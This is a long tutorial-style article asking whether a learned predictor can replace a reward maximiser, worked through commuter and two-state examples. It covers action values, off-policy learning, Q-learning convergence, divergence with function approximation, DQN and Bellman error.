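# Whether a learned predictor can replace a reward maximiser

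## Predictors, reward maximisers and what replacing one with the other means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that act repeatedly in an environment and receive a number, the reward, based on the results. A *reward maximiser* is a system that selects its actions, or is trained to select them, for the highest expected total reward. A *predictor* is a model trained to reduce the error between its outputs and observed targets, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the next word of a text. Its training score measures only this error, not what anyone does with the output. Predictions can still guide action. For example, someone who can forecast how long each route home will take can compare the forecasts and choose the fastest route.

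Reinforcement learning has a similar standard division. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates value-based methods, which aim to estimate future reward accurately and choose actions from those estimates, from policy optimisation, which directly adjusts the rule for choosing actions to raise the expected reward. A value-based method still ends with a small maximising step, since it picks the action with the largest estimate. Whether a predictor can replace a reward maximiser is therefore partly a question of how much that step contributes and how accurate the predictions must be before it can be trusted.

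### The journey home as a decision problem

A commuter leaving the office each evening can take the bus or the tram. The *state* is everything relevant to her choice, such as her location, the time and the weather. Taking the bus and taking the tram are *actions*. The *reward* for each leg of the trip is the number of minutes she saves compared with walking it. After each leg she is somewhere new and chooses again. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how she got there, the problem is a *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.

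A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The *return* is the total reward from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so the discount mildly favours getting there sooner. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three readings of the factor: a plain preference for early reward, a chance of 1 − γ at each step that the task ends, or a device that makes learning less noisy. The last reading fits practice best, Jensen remarks, because researchers generally evaluate trained agents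 without any discount. The commuter's trip is short and certain to end, so γ can be 1 and a minute is a minute.

The *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking an action now and following a stated policy afterwards. Suppose the bus saves her 10 minutes over walking every evening. The tram saves 12 minutes on four evenings out of five, but on the fifth it breaks down and gets her home 3 minutes later than walking would. The tram saves (4 × 12 − 3) / 5 = 9 minutes on average, so the action values are 10 for the bus and 9 for the tram. The *greedy choice* is the action with the highest predicted value, which is the bus if the predictions are right.

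### What the predictor predicts

A predictor can help the commuter in quite different ways, depending on what its training data asked of it.

One possibility is to predict the value of an action. Each training example pairs a state and an action with the return that followed, so the records must include rewards. The model predicts the return for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

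Another approach is to predict what an expert would do. The examples pair a state with the action that an experienced traveller took, and they need no rewards. The model outputs probabilities, and the training loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that occurred. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) illustrates this with a weather forecast. If the model gave rain a 30% chance and it rains, the loss is −log 0.3. The book also notes that the true conditional distribution minimises this loss on average. If the expert takes the bus on nine evenings in ten, the ideal predictor therefore assigns 0.9 to taking the bus and 0.1 to not taking it. This predictor can yield two different policies, since sampling from its probabilities reproduces the expert's habits, including lapses, while always choosing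 the likelier action means taking the bus every time.

Predicting the right action sounds like classification, and Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, made the connection exact for two actions. They proved that the total amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy equals the sum of its shortfalls at each step. The shortfall at a step is measured in the situations that the policy's own earlier choices produced, assuming the best possible play afterwards. This sum also holds for more than two actions and requires no assumption about how the environment behaves. Langford and Zadrozny declined to conclude that reinforcement learning is classification, because someone must first know which action was correct, and that means tracing a late reward back to the early choice that earned it. An expert's record supplies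 the correct actions to the extent that the expert is good.

The remaining target is the whole sequence of state, action, reward, next state, next action and so on, with the model predicting each item from those before it. Such a model represents both the environment and the traveller in one set of parameters. The user still has to decide how to choose an action with it. They can let it continue the record, which yields the sort of action the recorded travellers took, compare the outcomes it forecasts for each action, or specify a good outcome and ask which action tends to go with it. These methods can lead to different actions from the same model.

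### Two senses of "replace"

A predictor replaces a reward maximiser in the weaker sense if it earns nearly as much reward in the situations that matter to whoever is asking. In the stronger sense, it must also choose the same action, or assign the same probabilities to actions, in every situation, including unfamiliar ones.

Langford and Zadrozny point out that a policy can perform as well as the best one while visiting a very different spread of situations. If the tram were as quick as the bus, a bus rider and a tram rider would have equal returns every evening, but their returns would differ on the first day of a tram strike.

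A policy can behave almost exactly like the best one and still get much less reward. Jensen uses a small grid world where each move gives −1, reaching the goal gives +50 and stepping off a cliff gives −100. The shortest safe path runs along the cliff edge. If a policy matches the best one on every square except one on that path, where it steps off the cliff, each trip ends with −100 instead of +50, even though the policy would score highly on a count of agreements.

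Jensen's grid also shows that a predictor can replace a reward maximiser in the weaker sense after learning roughly correct values for only part of the grid. A greedy agent that learned values from its own experience gradually reached the best policy from its usual starting corner. Late in training, its values near the path from that corner resembled the correct ones, but it had not learned the values of distant squares, which it rarely or never visited. The predictor was therefore sufficient when measured by reward from the usual start, but its training gives no reason to expect a good move if the agent starts in a far corner.

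### Why exact action values would be enough

Returns vary from evening to evening, so a value predictor cannot match each one. What it should aim for depends on the error that training penalises. For a random outcome Z and a guess b, the average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Z − b)²] = Var(Z) + (E[Z] − b)²

The guess b doesn't affect the variance, and the other part is zero when b equals the mean, so minimising squared error gives the average outcome. When the model can give a separate answer for each state and action, the same argument applies to each. The minimiser is then the *conditional mean*, the average return given that state and action, which is the action value. For models that cannot represent every function, Foster and Rakhlin add the condition that the model can express the true conditional mean. Otherwise, training finds only the best available approximation.

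For the tram, the choice of error measure changes which guess is best. A guess of 9 minutes gives an average squared error of 36, and a guess of 12, the usual result, gives 45. The average absolute errors are 4.8 and 3, so 12 becomes the better guess. The best predictor under absolute error would therefore report 12 for the tram and 10 for the bus, and a greedy commuter who relied on it would board the tram every evening and lose a minute on average.

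Suppose now that the predictor reports exact *optimal* action values, meaning the expected return from each action when every later choice is the best one. No policy can have a higher expected return than the largest of these values, because after its first action it can do no better than the best continuation. The greedy policy, which picks an action with the largest value at every step, achieves this maximum. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes it as well known that this policy is optimal. It needs no further planning, because the values already account for each action's later consequences.

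Averages of recorded returns depend on the policy that the recorded person followed after each choice, which may not be optimal. If all the tram trips came from someone who gets off a stop early and walks, their average understates what the tram offers to a passenger who stays aboard. Choosing greedily by another policy's exact values still gives an improved policy, as *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making* (2020) explains, and repeating the cycle of evaluating and improving leads to an optimal one, though a single round may not.

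### Small errors, wrong choices

Real predictions are inexact. The *value error* is the gap between a predicted action value and the true one. The true values are 10 for the bus and 9 for the tram, and the trip ends after this one choice.

| Predictor | Bus (true 10) | Tram (true 9) | Mean squared value error | Greedy choice | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.4 | 9.6 | 0.36 | Tram | 1 |
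| B | 20 | 9 | 50 | Bus | 0 |

Predictor A is off by 0.6 of a minute on each action and leads to the wrong choice, while predictor B is very wrong about the bus but leads to the right one. A greedy choice depends only on the order of the predictions, so adding the same amount to both changes their errors without changing the choice. Training on squared error would still favour A, because B's squared error is well over a hundred times larger.

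Accuracy does buy a guarantee, though. Let Q be the true values, Q̂ the predicted ones, a\* the best action and â the greedy choice. Foster and Rakhlin split the loss into three differences:

Q(a\*) − Q(â) = [Q(a\*) − Q̂(a\*)] + [Q̂(a\*) − Q̂(â)] + [Q̂(â) − Q(â)]

If no value error exceeds e, the outer brackets are each at most e. The middle bracket is zero or negative because â has the highest prediction, so the loss is at most 2e. Predictor A has e = 0.6, so it could lose at most 1.2 minutes, and it actually loses 1. The greedy choice must be right whenever the best action leads the next best by more than 2e. If the lead is one minute, for example, the choice is right as long as every error is below half a minute. For sequential decisions, *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) tightened an earlier guarantee of the same kind, that small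 errors cannot make a greedy policy arbitrarily bad.

A small e rules out a large loss, but a large e, as with predictor B, is compatible with either a small or a large loss. e is the worst-case error over actions, whereas the error measured in training is an average over data. Strictly, the bound requires accuracy on only two actions, the best one and the chosen one, but nobody knows in advance which two those are.

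### Coverage, and learning from another's choices

Suppose the records hold 1,000 evenings, 990 by bus and 10 by tram. A predictor gives the bus its correct value of 10 and the tram a value of 14, which is 5 too high. Its average error over the recorded evenings is 0.05 minutes. The greedy commuter then takes the tram every evening, and the average error rises to 5 minutes, a hundred times larger. The predictor hasn't changed, but the commuter always chooses the tram *because* the predictor overestimates its value, so every evening is now one where the prediction is wrong.

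*Coverage* is how far the data include the situations and actions the predictor will be asked about. If the records contained no tram trips, the model's error on them would be the same whether it predicted 3, 14 or 1,000 minutes for the tram. Foster and Rakhlin give a medical example, in which a doctor sees the effects of the treatments prescribed but never those of the treatments withheld. Treating more patients in the same way improves the estimate for that treatment but not for the alternatives.

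The difficulty is sharpest in *off-policy learning*, learning about one policy from data produced by another. The data may come from an earlier version of the same system, a different system or people. McGill University's *Off-Policy Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the usual minimum condition, that any action the policy under study might take in a state must have some chance of appearing in the data for that state. Weighting each recorded return by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies then corrects for the mismatch. If the recorded commuter takes the tram one evening in ten and the question concerns someone who always takes it, each tram trip counts ten times and each bus trip not at all. If the recorded commuter never takes the tram, this correction is impossible because the data contain no tram trips to weight.

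Even when the coverage condition holds, a long task can leave little data on any given plan. If a trip involves ten two-way choices and the recorded traveller tossed a fair coin at each, on average only one trip in 1,024 follows a given plan throughout, so the estimate for that plan is based on just a few trips.

A learner that chooses its own actions can gather the missing data, but it may never do so if it always chooses greedily. Foster and Rakhlin consider two options, one that always gives a reward of ½ and one that gives 1 with probability ¾ and otherwise nothing. The learner tries each once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far. With probability ¼, the better option gives nothing on its single trial. The learner then never returns to it and loses an average reward of ¼ per round. Its predictions are still correct from then on, because it predicts ½ for the option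 it takes and receives ½ every time. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to partial feedback, and say that fitting the data would be a sound strategy if every round revealed the rewards of both options.

The simplest remedy is to act at random now and then. Under an *ε-greedy* policy, the learner makes the greedy choice with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly among all actions. In an example of Murphy's with two actions and ε = 0.1, the favoured action gets 95% of the trials and the other gets 5%. The random trials reduce reward, since some go to actions that past experience already suggests are poor. But they keep every action in the data, and they let the learner collect experience with the partly random policy while it estimates the values of the greedy policy intended for final use.

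## Q-learning with a table of values

An agent could choose its actions using exact optimal action values alone, but nobody can observe these values directly, because recorded returns also reflect any poor later choices. *Q-learning* estimates the optimal values one step at a time from experience that may include such choices. In its simplest form, it keeps a table with one number for each state-action pair.

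Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). In *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls starting from a 1962 book on *dynamic programming*, a family of methods that calculate the best policy for a Markov decision process whose probabilities and rewards are all known. He wondered whether a small animal inside such a process could also learn the best policy if it saw one state at a time and knew none of the probabilities. One-step Q-learning was the simplest method he found for doing this.

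### The Bellman optimality equation

The optimal action values, written Q\*, satisfy an equation that ties each value to the values one step later:

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to next state s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. So an action's value is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

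This is the *Bellman optimality equation*. Q\* appears on both sides, but *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) shows that exactly one table satisfies the equation when γ is below 1. It also shows that the absolute value of each entry in that table is at most the largest reward divided by 1 − γ.

A problem with two states is small enough to solve by hand. In state A, "take" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while "wait" gives 0 and leads to state B. In B, "collect" gives 2 and "leave" gives 0, and both end the episode. Because "take", "collect" and "leave" end the episode, their values equal their rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value of "wait" is 0 + 0.9 × max(2, 0) = 1.8. This is more than the 1 from "take", so the best plan from A is to wait and then collect.

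That calculation used the rewards and the knowledge that waiting leads to B. A Q-learner starts without either.

### Watkins's update

Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′. It then computes the *temporal-difference error*

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and changes one entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Q without the star is the current table of estimates. The first two terms of δ form the *target*, and δ is the gap between the target and the current prediction. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the gap the update closes. If the trip ends at this step, there is no later value, so the target is just r.

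The formula no longer contains the transition probabilities. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, explain why they can be left out. The environment produces each next state with the right probability, so a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the average in the Bellman equation. This works only because the maximum is inside the average. If the learner stored one value per state instead of one per action, it would have to average each action's outcomes before taking the maximum, but a single transition shows the outcome of only one action.

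The *Bellman error* of a table entry is the difference between its predicted value and the expected sum of the reward and the discounted predicted value one step later. The temporal-difference error for a state-action pair is a noisy sample of that pair's Bellman error.

A learner with α = 0.5 and a table initially full of zeros repeats the same trip, waiting in A and collecting in B. It updates the value of "wait" when it reaches B and the value of "collect" when the trip ends.

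| Pass | Target for "wait" | Q(A, wait) after update | Q(B, collect) after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.46 | 1.94 |

On the first pass the learner earns 2 for collecting, but the estimate for "wait" stays at 0 because the estimate for B was still 0 when the learner updated "wait". On the second pass the estimate for B is 1, so the target for "wait" is 0.9 and the estimate for "wait" moves halfway to it. That estimate first exceeds 1, the true value of "take", on the fourth pass. After n passes it equals 1.8 × (1 − (n + 1)/2ⁿ), which is 1.78 after ten passes and approaches 1.8.

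A learner that had the exact value of "take" and stopped after three passes would therefore choose "take", even though waiting had turned out better every time. The delay grows with the length of the task. Each pass carries the reward back by one step, so if a 50-step trip gives a reward only at the end, the first step's value does not change until the fiftieth pass.

### How the update differs from ordinary regression

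In ordinary regression, the targets come from observations and stay fixed while the model changes. For example, a forecaster can check a rainfall forecast against a rain gauge, and adjusting the forecast does not change the gauge's reading.

Each Q-learning update resembles a regression step if the target is held fixed, because moving a prediction towards a number by a fraction α of the gap is one step of gradient descent on half the squared error. But the target for "wait" contains the learner's own estimate for B, so it rose from 0 to 0.90 to 1.35 while the environment stayed the same. Training a prediction towards a later prediction is called *bootstrapping*.

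A small training error is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy here than in ordinary regression. On the first pass, the prediction and target for "wait" were both 0, so the temporal-difference error was zero even though the value error was 1.8.

The learner could avoid bootstrapping by updating only at the end of each trip, using the return it received, which is always 1.8 for waiting and collecting. With α = 0.5, the estimates for "wait" would be 0.9, 1.35, 1.58 and 1.69, passing the value of "take" on the second trip instead of the fourth. This is ordinary regression on observed returns and needs no model of the environment. AIQI, an idealised agent, also acts by predicting its own returns.

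The two methods differ when the learner makes a poor choice. Suppose that after four good trips it waits and then leaves with nothing. The observed return is 0, so regression on returns cuts the estimate for "wait" from 1.69 to 0.84, below the value of "take". Q-learning raises its estimate from 1.24 to 1.46, just as it would have if the learner had collected. Its target uses the larger of the two values in B, whichever action the learner took there, and leaving affects only the entry for "leave".

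Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method. Singh et al. (2000) say such methods can update values using hypothetical actions, meaning actions the agent did not execute. Because of the maximum, the target describes a traveller who makes the best choice in B according to the current table, even if no such traveller produced the data.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong policy

A traveller who leaves B half the time receives an average reward of 1 in B, so under this policy "wait" is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A predictor trained on this traveller can learn that value perfectly. It also learns that "take" is worth 1, so a greedy agent using these predictions chooses "take" in A and earns 1, when it could have earned 1.8.

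The loss of 0.8 occurs even though the prediction of 0.9 is correct for a traveller who waits and *then behaves as before*. An agent that would collect every time once it reached B needs a different number.

*SARSA* learns values of this kind step by step. Rummery and Niranjan (1994) introduced it under another name, and the present one lists what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Its target is

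r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. For the traveller who leaves half the time, once the values in B are correct, the target for "wait" is 1.8 on half the trips and 0 on the others. With a suitably falling learning rate, the estimate settles at 0.9.

SARSA is an *on-policy* method, because it learns the values of the policy that produces its data. If that policy never changes, SARSA only predicts its consequences. But the policy can change, and making greedy choices is one way to improve it. For example, a traveller might start with a policy of always waiting in A and leaving B half the time, which gives a return of 0.9 from A.

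1. Evaluating this policy gives 1 for "take", 0.9 for "wait", 2 for "collect" and 0 for "leave". The greedy choices are "take" in A and "collect" in B, and the return from A rises to 1.
2. Evaluating the new policy raises the value of "wait" to 1.8, because the traveller would now always collect. The greedy choice in A changes to "wait", and the return rises to 1.8.
3. Evaluating again changes no choice, so the process stops.

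The first round corrected the choice in B, and the second corrected the choice in A, which depended on it. This procedure is *policy iteration*, and it never makes a policy worse when the evaluations are exact. Taking the greedy action once and then returning to the old policy gives at least the old return, since the old policy's action was among the options. The same argument applies at every later step. A finite problem has finitely many ways to assign an action to each state, so the greedy choices eventually stop changing. The values then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so the policy is optimal.

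The second evaluation needs data about waiting, although the policy being evaluated never waits. In practice, SARSA usually learns from an ε-greedy policy. With ε = 0.1, the traveller in B collects 95% of the time, so "wait" is worth 0.95 × 1.8 = 1.71 and the greedy choice in A is correct. For that value to reach 1.8, ε must fall to zero, but slowly enough that the learner keeps gathering data. Singh et al. note that convergence proofs for on-policy methods have to specify the exploration in more detail because the update depends heavily on the actions the agent takes.

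Q-learning evaluates and improves a policy in the same update. It never has to finish evaluating the traveller who leaves half the time, because each target already uses the highest value in the current table for any choice in B.

### When the table converges

Watkins's thesis sketched a proof that the values converge. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student, wrote to him to point out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, and the two published a corrected proof. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, show that every entry of the table converges to its optimal value with probability 1 under these conditions:

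- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and γ is below 1.
- Rewards have a fixed bound.
- The table stores a separate value for each pair of state and action.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the learning rates lie between 0 and 1 and add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum.

The theorem also holds without discounting if every policy eventually reaches a state that ends the task, as in the journey home. The data need not come from the greedy policy or any other particular policy, and successive updates need not come from one continuous trip.

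The two sums in the last condition prevent different failures. If the learning rates shrink too fast, learning stops early. With rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error remains forever, even when the target is constant, because successive updates multiply the error by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and the product of these factors is 1/2. If the rates do not shrink, random outcomes keep moving the estimate. For the commuter's unreliable tram, a learner with a constant rate of 0.5 would keep fluctuating around the true value of 9 with a standard deviation of about 3.5 minutes, so on many evenings it would rank the tram above the bus, which is worth 10. The two-state example converges with a constant rate only because nothing in it is random.

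A rate of 1/k on the k-th visit meets both conditions and makes the estimate a plain average of all past targets. Humphrys explains that each pair should have its own rate because a new sample should count for a lot after few visits and hardly move the average after many. But the average retains outdated targets. In the two-state example, a rate of 1/k gives "wait" the values 0, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.35, because the first target, 0, stays in the average. After ten passes the estimate is 1.62, compared with 1.78 at the constant rate, so a rate can meet the theorem's conditions and still learn slowly.

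### Why the errors shrink

Jaakkola and colleagues proved convergence by bounding the error that remains after applying the Bellman equation. Suppose no entry in the table is wrong by more than d. Then the maximum over actions in any state is also wrong by at most d, since changing every number in a list by at most d cannot change the largest by more than d. The expected target multiplies this maximum by γ and adds the reward, which the environment supplies without bias, so the target is wrong by at most γd.

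If the learner could replace every entry with its expected target at once, the largest error would shrink by the factor γ each time. This is the *contraction* property. With γ = 0.9, 22 such sweeps cut the largest error at least tenfold, while γ = 0.99 requires 230. Real Q-learning changes one entry at a time and uses noisy samples, so Jaakkola and colleagues also used a result from the theory of stochastic approximation, which studies noisy step-by-step estimation. The falling learning rates average out the noise, and the contraction moves the average towards Q\*.

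Watkins and Dayan took a different approach in 1992, using an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience, and the newest card is on top of the deck. To play an action in a state, the player searches down from the top for a card with the same state and action, then flips a coin weighted by that card's learning rate. On heads, the player receives the reward on the card and moves to its next state, with only the older cards left. On tails, the player searches further down. If the player reaches the bottom card, the game ends and the player receives the initial table value.

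At any moment, the Q-learning table contains exactly the optimal values of this game, which is built from the learner's records. After two passes of the two-state example, waiting from A earns a reward only if one coin selects the second "wait" card and another selects the first "collect" card, which has a reward of 2. The value is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.45, as in the table above. As cards accumulate, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values approach Q\*.

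Both proofs need the separate table entries. Watkins and Dayan mention that the thesis had already shown Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations. With neural networks, the values can diverge.

### Exploration

The requirement of infinitely many visits follows from the learning rates. Regehr and Ayoub point out that the rates cannot exceed 1, so a pair's rates can add up to infinity only if the learner visits that pair infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this condition may seem strong, but argue that in an environment with random outcomes, no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

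A purely greedy learner can easily violate the condition. If it tries "take" first in the two-state example, it never waits and loses 0.8 on every trip. With ε = 0.1, the learner would wait on only 5% of its visits to A. It must wait at least four times to bring its estimate for "wait" above 1 here, which would take 80 visits on average.

Exploration is harder in larger problems. Watkins shows a half-finished run on a grid of 500 by 500 squares, with ε = 0.1 and initial values below the true ones. High values spread slowly outward from the target square in uneven fingers, and the agent still followed inefficient "path habits" inside the area it had learned. If the initial values were above the true ones, untried actions would look attractive and even a greedy agent would try them. Watkins says this works well on a tiny grid but leads to excessive exploration in a larger state space. He considers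 reinforcement learning to be, in a sense, "half an algorithm", with the control of exploration as the other half.

The theorem also does not cover the reward earned during learning. A learner that always acts at random can satisfy all the theorem's conditions and end up with a perfect table while earning far less than its greedy policy would.

### How small errors add up over many steps

No learner completes infinitely many visits, so the final table always contains some error. For a single decision, a greedy choice loses at most 2e if no value error exceeds e. For repeated decisions, Singh and Yee showed that the expected discounted loss from any starting state is at most

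2e / (1 − γ)

*Upper bounds on policy loss* gives a short version of the proof. Let L be the largest loss from any state. In the state with that loss, the greedy action loses at most 2e compared with the best action, assuming perfect play afterwards. But from the next state the agent follows its own imperfect policy, which loses at most a further L, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2e + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2e/(1 − γ).

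At γ = 0.99 the bound is 200e. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 100, and an error of 0.5 in the values, half a percent of the range, allows a loss of up to 100. A commuter can lose this much if she chooses between the bus and the tram every evening for ever, and the reward is 1 for the bus and 0 for the tram. The optimal values are 100 for the bus and 99 for the tram, because taking the tram this evening and the bus from then on lowers her return by only 1. A predictor that gives 99.5 for both is off by 0.5 on each. If she breaks the tie in favour of the tram every evening, her return is 0 instead of 100.

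In many tasks, the loss is smaller than the bound allows. The predictor that gave 0.9 for "wait" had an error of 0.9 against the optimal value. The bound allows a loss of 18 for that error, but the actual loss was 0.8. Singh and Yee interpret their result as a loss at each step of about twice the approximation error, which is reasonable when errors are small and γ is not too close to 1.

The bound is hard to use in practice because nobody can calculate e without knowing Q\*. The Bellman error is easier to estimate because it compares each entry with the table's own estimate one step later. If no entry has a Bellman error above b, the contraction argument gives e ≤ b + γe, so e ≤ b/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the bound gives a maximum loss of 2b/(1 − γ)², or 20,000b at γ = 0.99. The learner can estimate b from experience, but only for the pairs it visits.

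Singh and Yee add that a policy with a small discounted loss may still fail the task completely. If a goal gives a reward of 1 after 20 steps and γ is 0.5, reaching it is worth about one millionth at the start, so a policy that never reaches it loses almost nothing by this measure. Lowering γ tightens the guarantee, but it can remove the reason to pursue a distant goal.

### What the method still maximises

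Q-learning learns a good policy by repeatedly correcting its predictions. Each update moves one prediction towards a target, and the greedy policy changes as the predictions change. The learner never has to adjust its policy directly for higher reward or work out which early action led to a later reward.

The target still includes the reward. If every reward in the two-state example were 0, a table of zeros would have no error and would give no reason to prefer any action. The learner also maximises twice, once when it uses the highest value in the next state to compute the target and again when it chooses an action. Replacing the maximum in the target with the value of the next action taken gives SARSA, which values "wait" at 0.9 if the traveller keeps leaving half the time. An agent that keeps the maximum in the target but chooses actions at random learns a value of 1.8 for "wait" but still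 waits only half the time. Jaakkola and colleagues note that when every state has just one action, Q-learning converges to the same predictions as a method for pure forecasting. In that case the maximum is taken over a single value, so the learner is only predicting.

The reward affects behaviour only through these corrections, so behaviour takes time to adjust when the reward changes. Suppose the table is fully trained and the reward for "collect" then drops from 2 to 1. Waiting is now worth 0.9, and "take" is the better choice. With α = 0.5, a greedy learner waits and collects six more times before the estimate for "wait" falls below 1, because the table still contains values learned from the old reward.

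## Q-learning with neural networks

The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires a separate table entry for every pair of state and action, and infinitely many visits to each pair. Few problems of interest are small enough for that. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, so a learner with camera input will hardly ever encounter the same state twice. A *neural network* replaces the table with a formula that uses the same adjustable numbers, the *weights*, for every state. Given a description of a state, it outputs a predicted value for each action, even if that state never occurred in training.

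The learning rule keeps the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between target and prediction, but applies it to the weights:

θ ← θ + αδ∇Q(s, a; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the gradient ∇Q gives how much the prediction for s and a would change per unit change in each weight. In a table, this gradient is 1 for the entry for s and a and 0 for the rest, so Watkins's update is a special case. In a network, one update changes the predictions for many states. This lets the learner generalise from few visits, but it may also change the prediction for the next state, which is used to compute the target.

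### How the values can diverge

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) showed the danger with an example that has two states and a single weight w. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself. The predictor assigns a value of w to the first state and 2w to the second. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0, and the predictor can represent them exactly with w = 0.

Suppose w = 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. An update on the first state has the target 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the prediction 1, so δ = 0.8 and w rises to 1.08. This also raises the prediction for the second state from 2 to 2.16, so the next target is 1.944 and the gap between target and prediction grows from 0.8 to 0.864. Each update on the first state multiplies w by 1.08, so w is about 2,200 after 100 updates.

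The contraction argument for tables fails here because the two predictions share a weight. The target is still closer to the truth than the worst prediction, since 1.8 is less than 2, but when the learner moves the first prediction towards the target, the second moves further from the truth.

Baird (1995) had already found a larger example, usually presented with seven states. Six outer states all lead to a central one, which leads back to itself, again with no rewards. Outer state i has the predicted value 2wᵢ + v and the central state has c + 2v, so the weight v contributes to all seven predictions. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every weight starts at 1 except c, which starts at 10. The outer predictions are then 3 and the central one is 12. If the learner updates all seven states equally, each outer state raises v by 8.88 times the learning rate, while the central state lowers it by only 0.24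 times the learning rate. The central prediction contains v twice, so it rises faster than the outer ones, and the weights grow without limit. Here too, the predictor can represent the true values exactly.

Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, cite both works for what researchers call the *deadly triad*: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. In the two-state example, removing any one of these stops the growth:

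- With a separate table entry for each state, the first prediction moves to 0.9 times the second and stops there.
- Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return of 0, and each update shrinks w by 10%.
- With on-policy data, the agent passes through the first state once and then stays in the second, where each update shrinks w by 4%. Two updates there outweigh one on the first state.

These examples have only one action per state, so the maximum in the Q-learning target has no effect. They are failures of prediction and could occur in a system that never chose an action. Practical Q-learning uses all three ingredients, which make divergence possible but not inevitable.

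### The deep Q-network of 2015

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published by Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind in 2015, is the best-known early success. Their *deep Q-network*, or DQN, learned to play Atari 2600 video games from the screen image and the score. They trained a separate network for each of 49 games, using the same design and settings throughout. On 29 of the games, DQN reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score.

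Two techniques helped keep training stable. *Experience replay* stores recent transitions and trains on random samples of them. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so random sampling keeps the latest stretch of play from dominating the updates. Storing transitions also lets the learner use each one many times. The *target network* is a copy of the main network that stays fixed during training except when the learner refreshes its weights at intervals. The training targets come from this copy, so between refreshes the learner is doing ordinary regression.

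A target network slows the feedback but does not always stop it. Suppose that in the two-state example the learner minimises the total squared error over both states before each refresh. If the frozen weight is w, both targets are 1.8w, and the new weight w′ that minimises (w′ − 1.8w)² + (2w′ − 1.8w)² is 1.08w. The weight still grows, by 8% at each refresh rather than with every update.

DQN also scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the first reward follows a long series of correct moves. Replaying stored experience cannot help when none of it contains a reward. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which added much more elaborate exploration, exceeded the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set. Most deep reinforcement learning methods that learn values still use some variation of DQN's basic method, according to *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024).

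### Bellman error and value error

Q-learning can diverge because its target moves when the weights move. To prevent this, Baird proposed letting training adjust both sides of the Bellman equation, a method now called *Bellman residual minimisation*. On the first of the two states, the Bellman error is w − 1.8w = −0.8w, and gradient descent on its square drives w to 0, the correct answer. Like ordinary regression, the method has a fixed objective that each small step reduces.

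The objective itself is the weak point. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied how well it tracks the value error when the task is to predict the values of a given policy. Write Δ for the value error at one step, Δ′ for the value error at the next, and E for the average over next steps. The Bellman error is then

Δ − γE[Δ′]

so errors in the same direction largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, a predictor that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If each prediction is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the average absolute Bellman error is 1. A predictor that is 100 too high everywhere also has a Bellman error of 1. Knowing that the average absolute Bellman error is 1 therefore places the average value error only somewhere between about 0.5 and 100.

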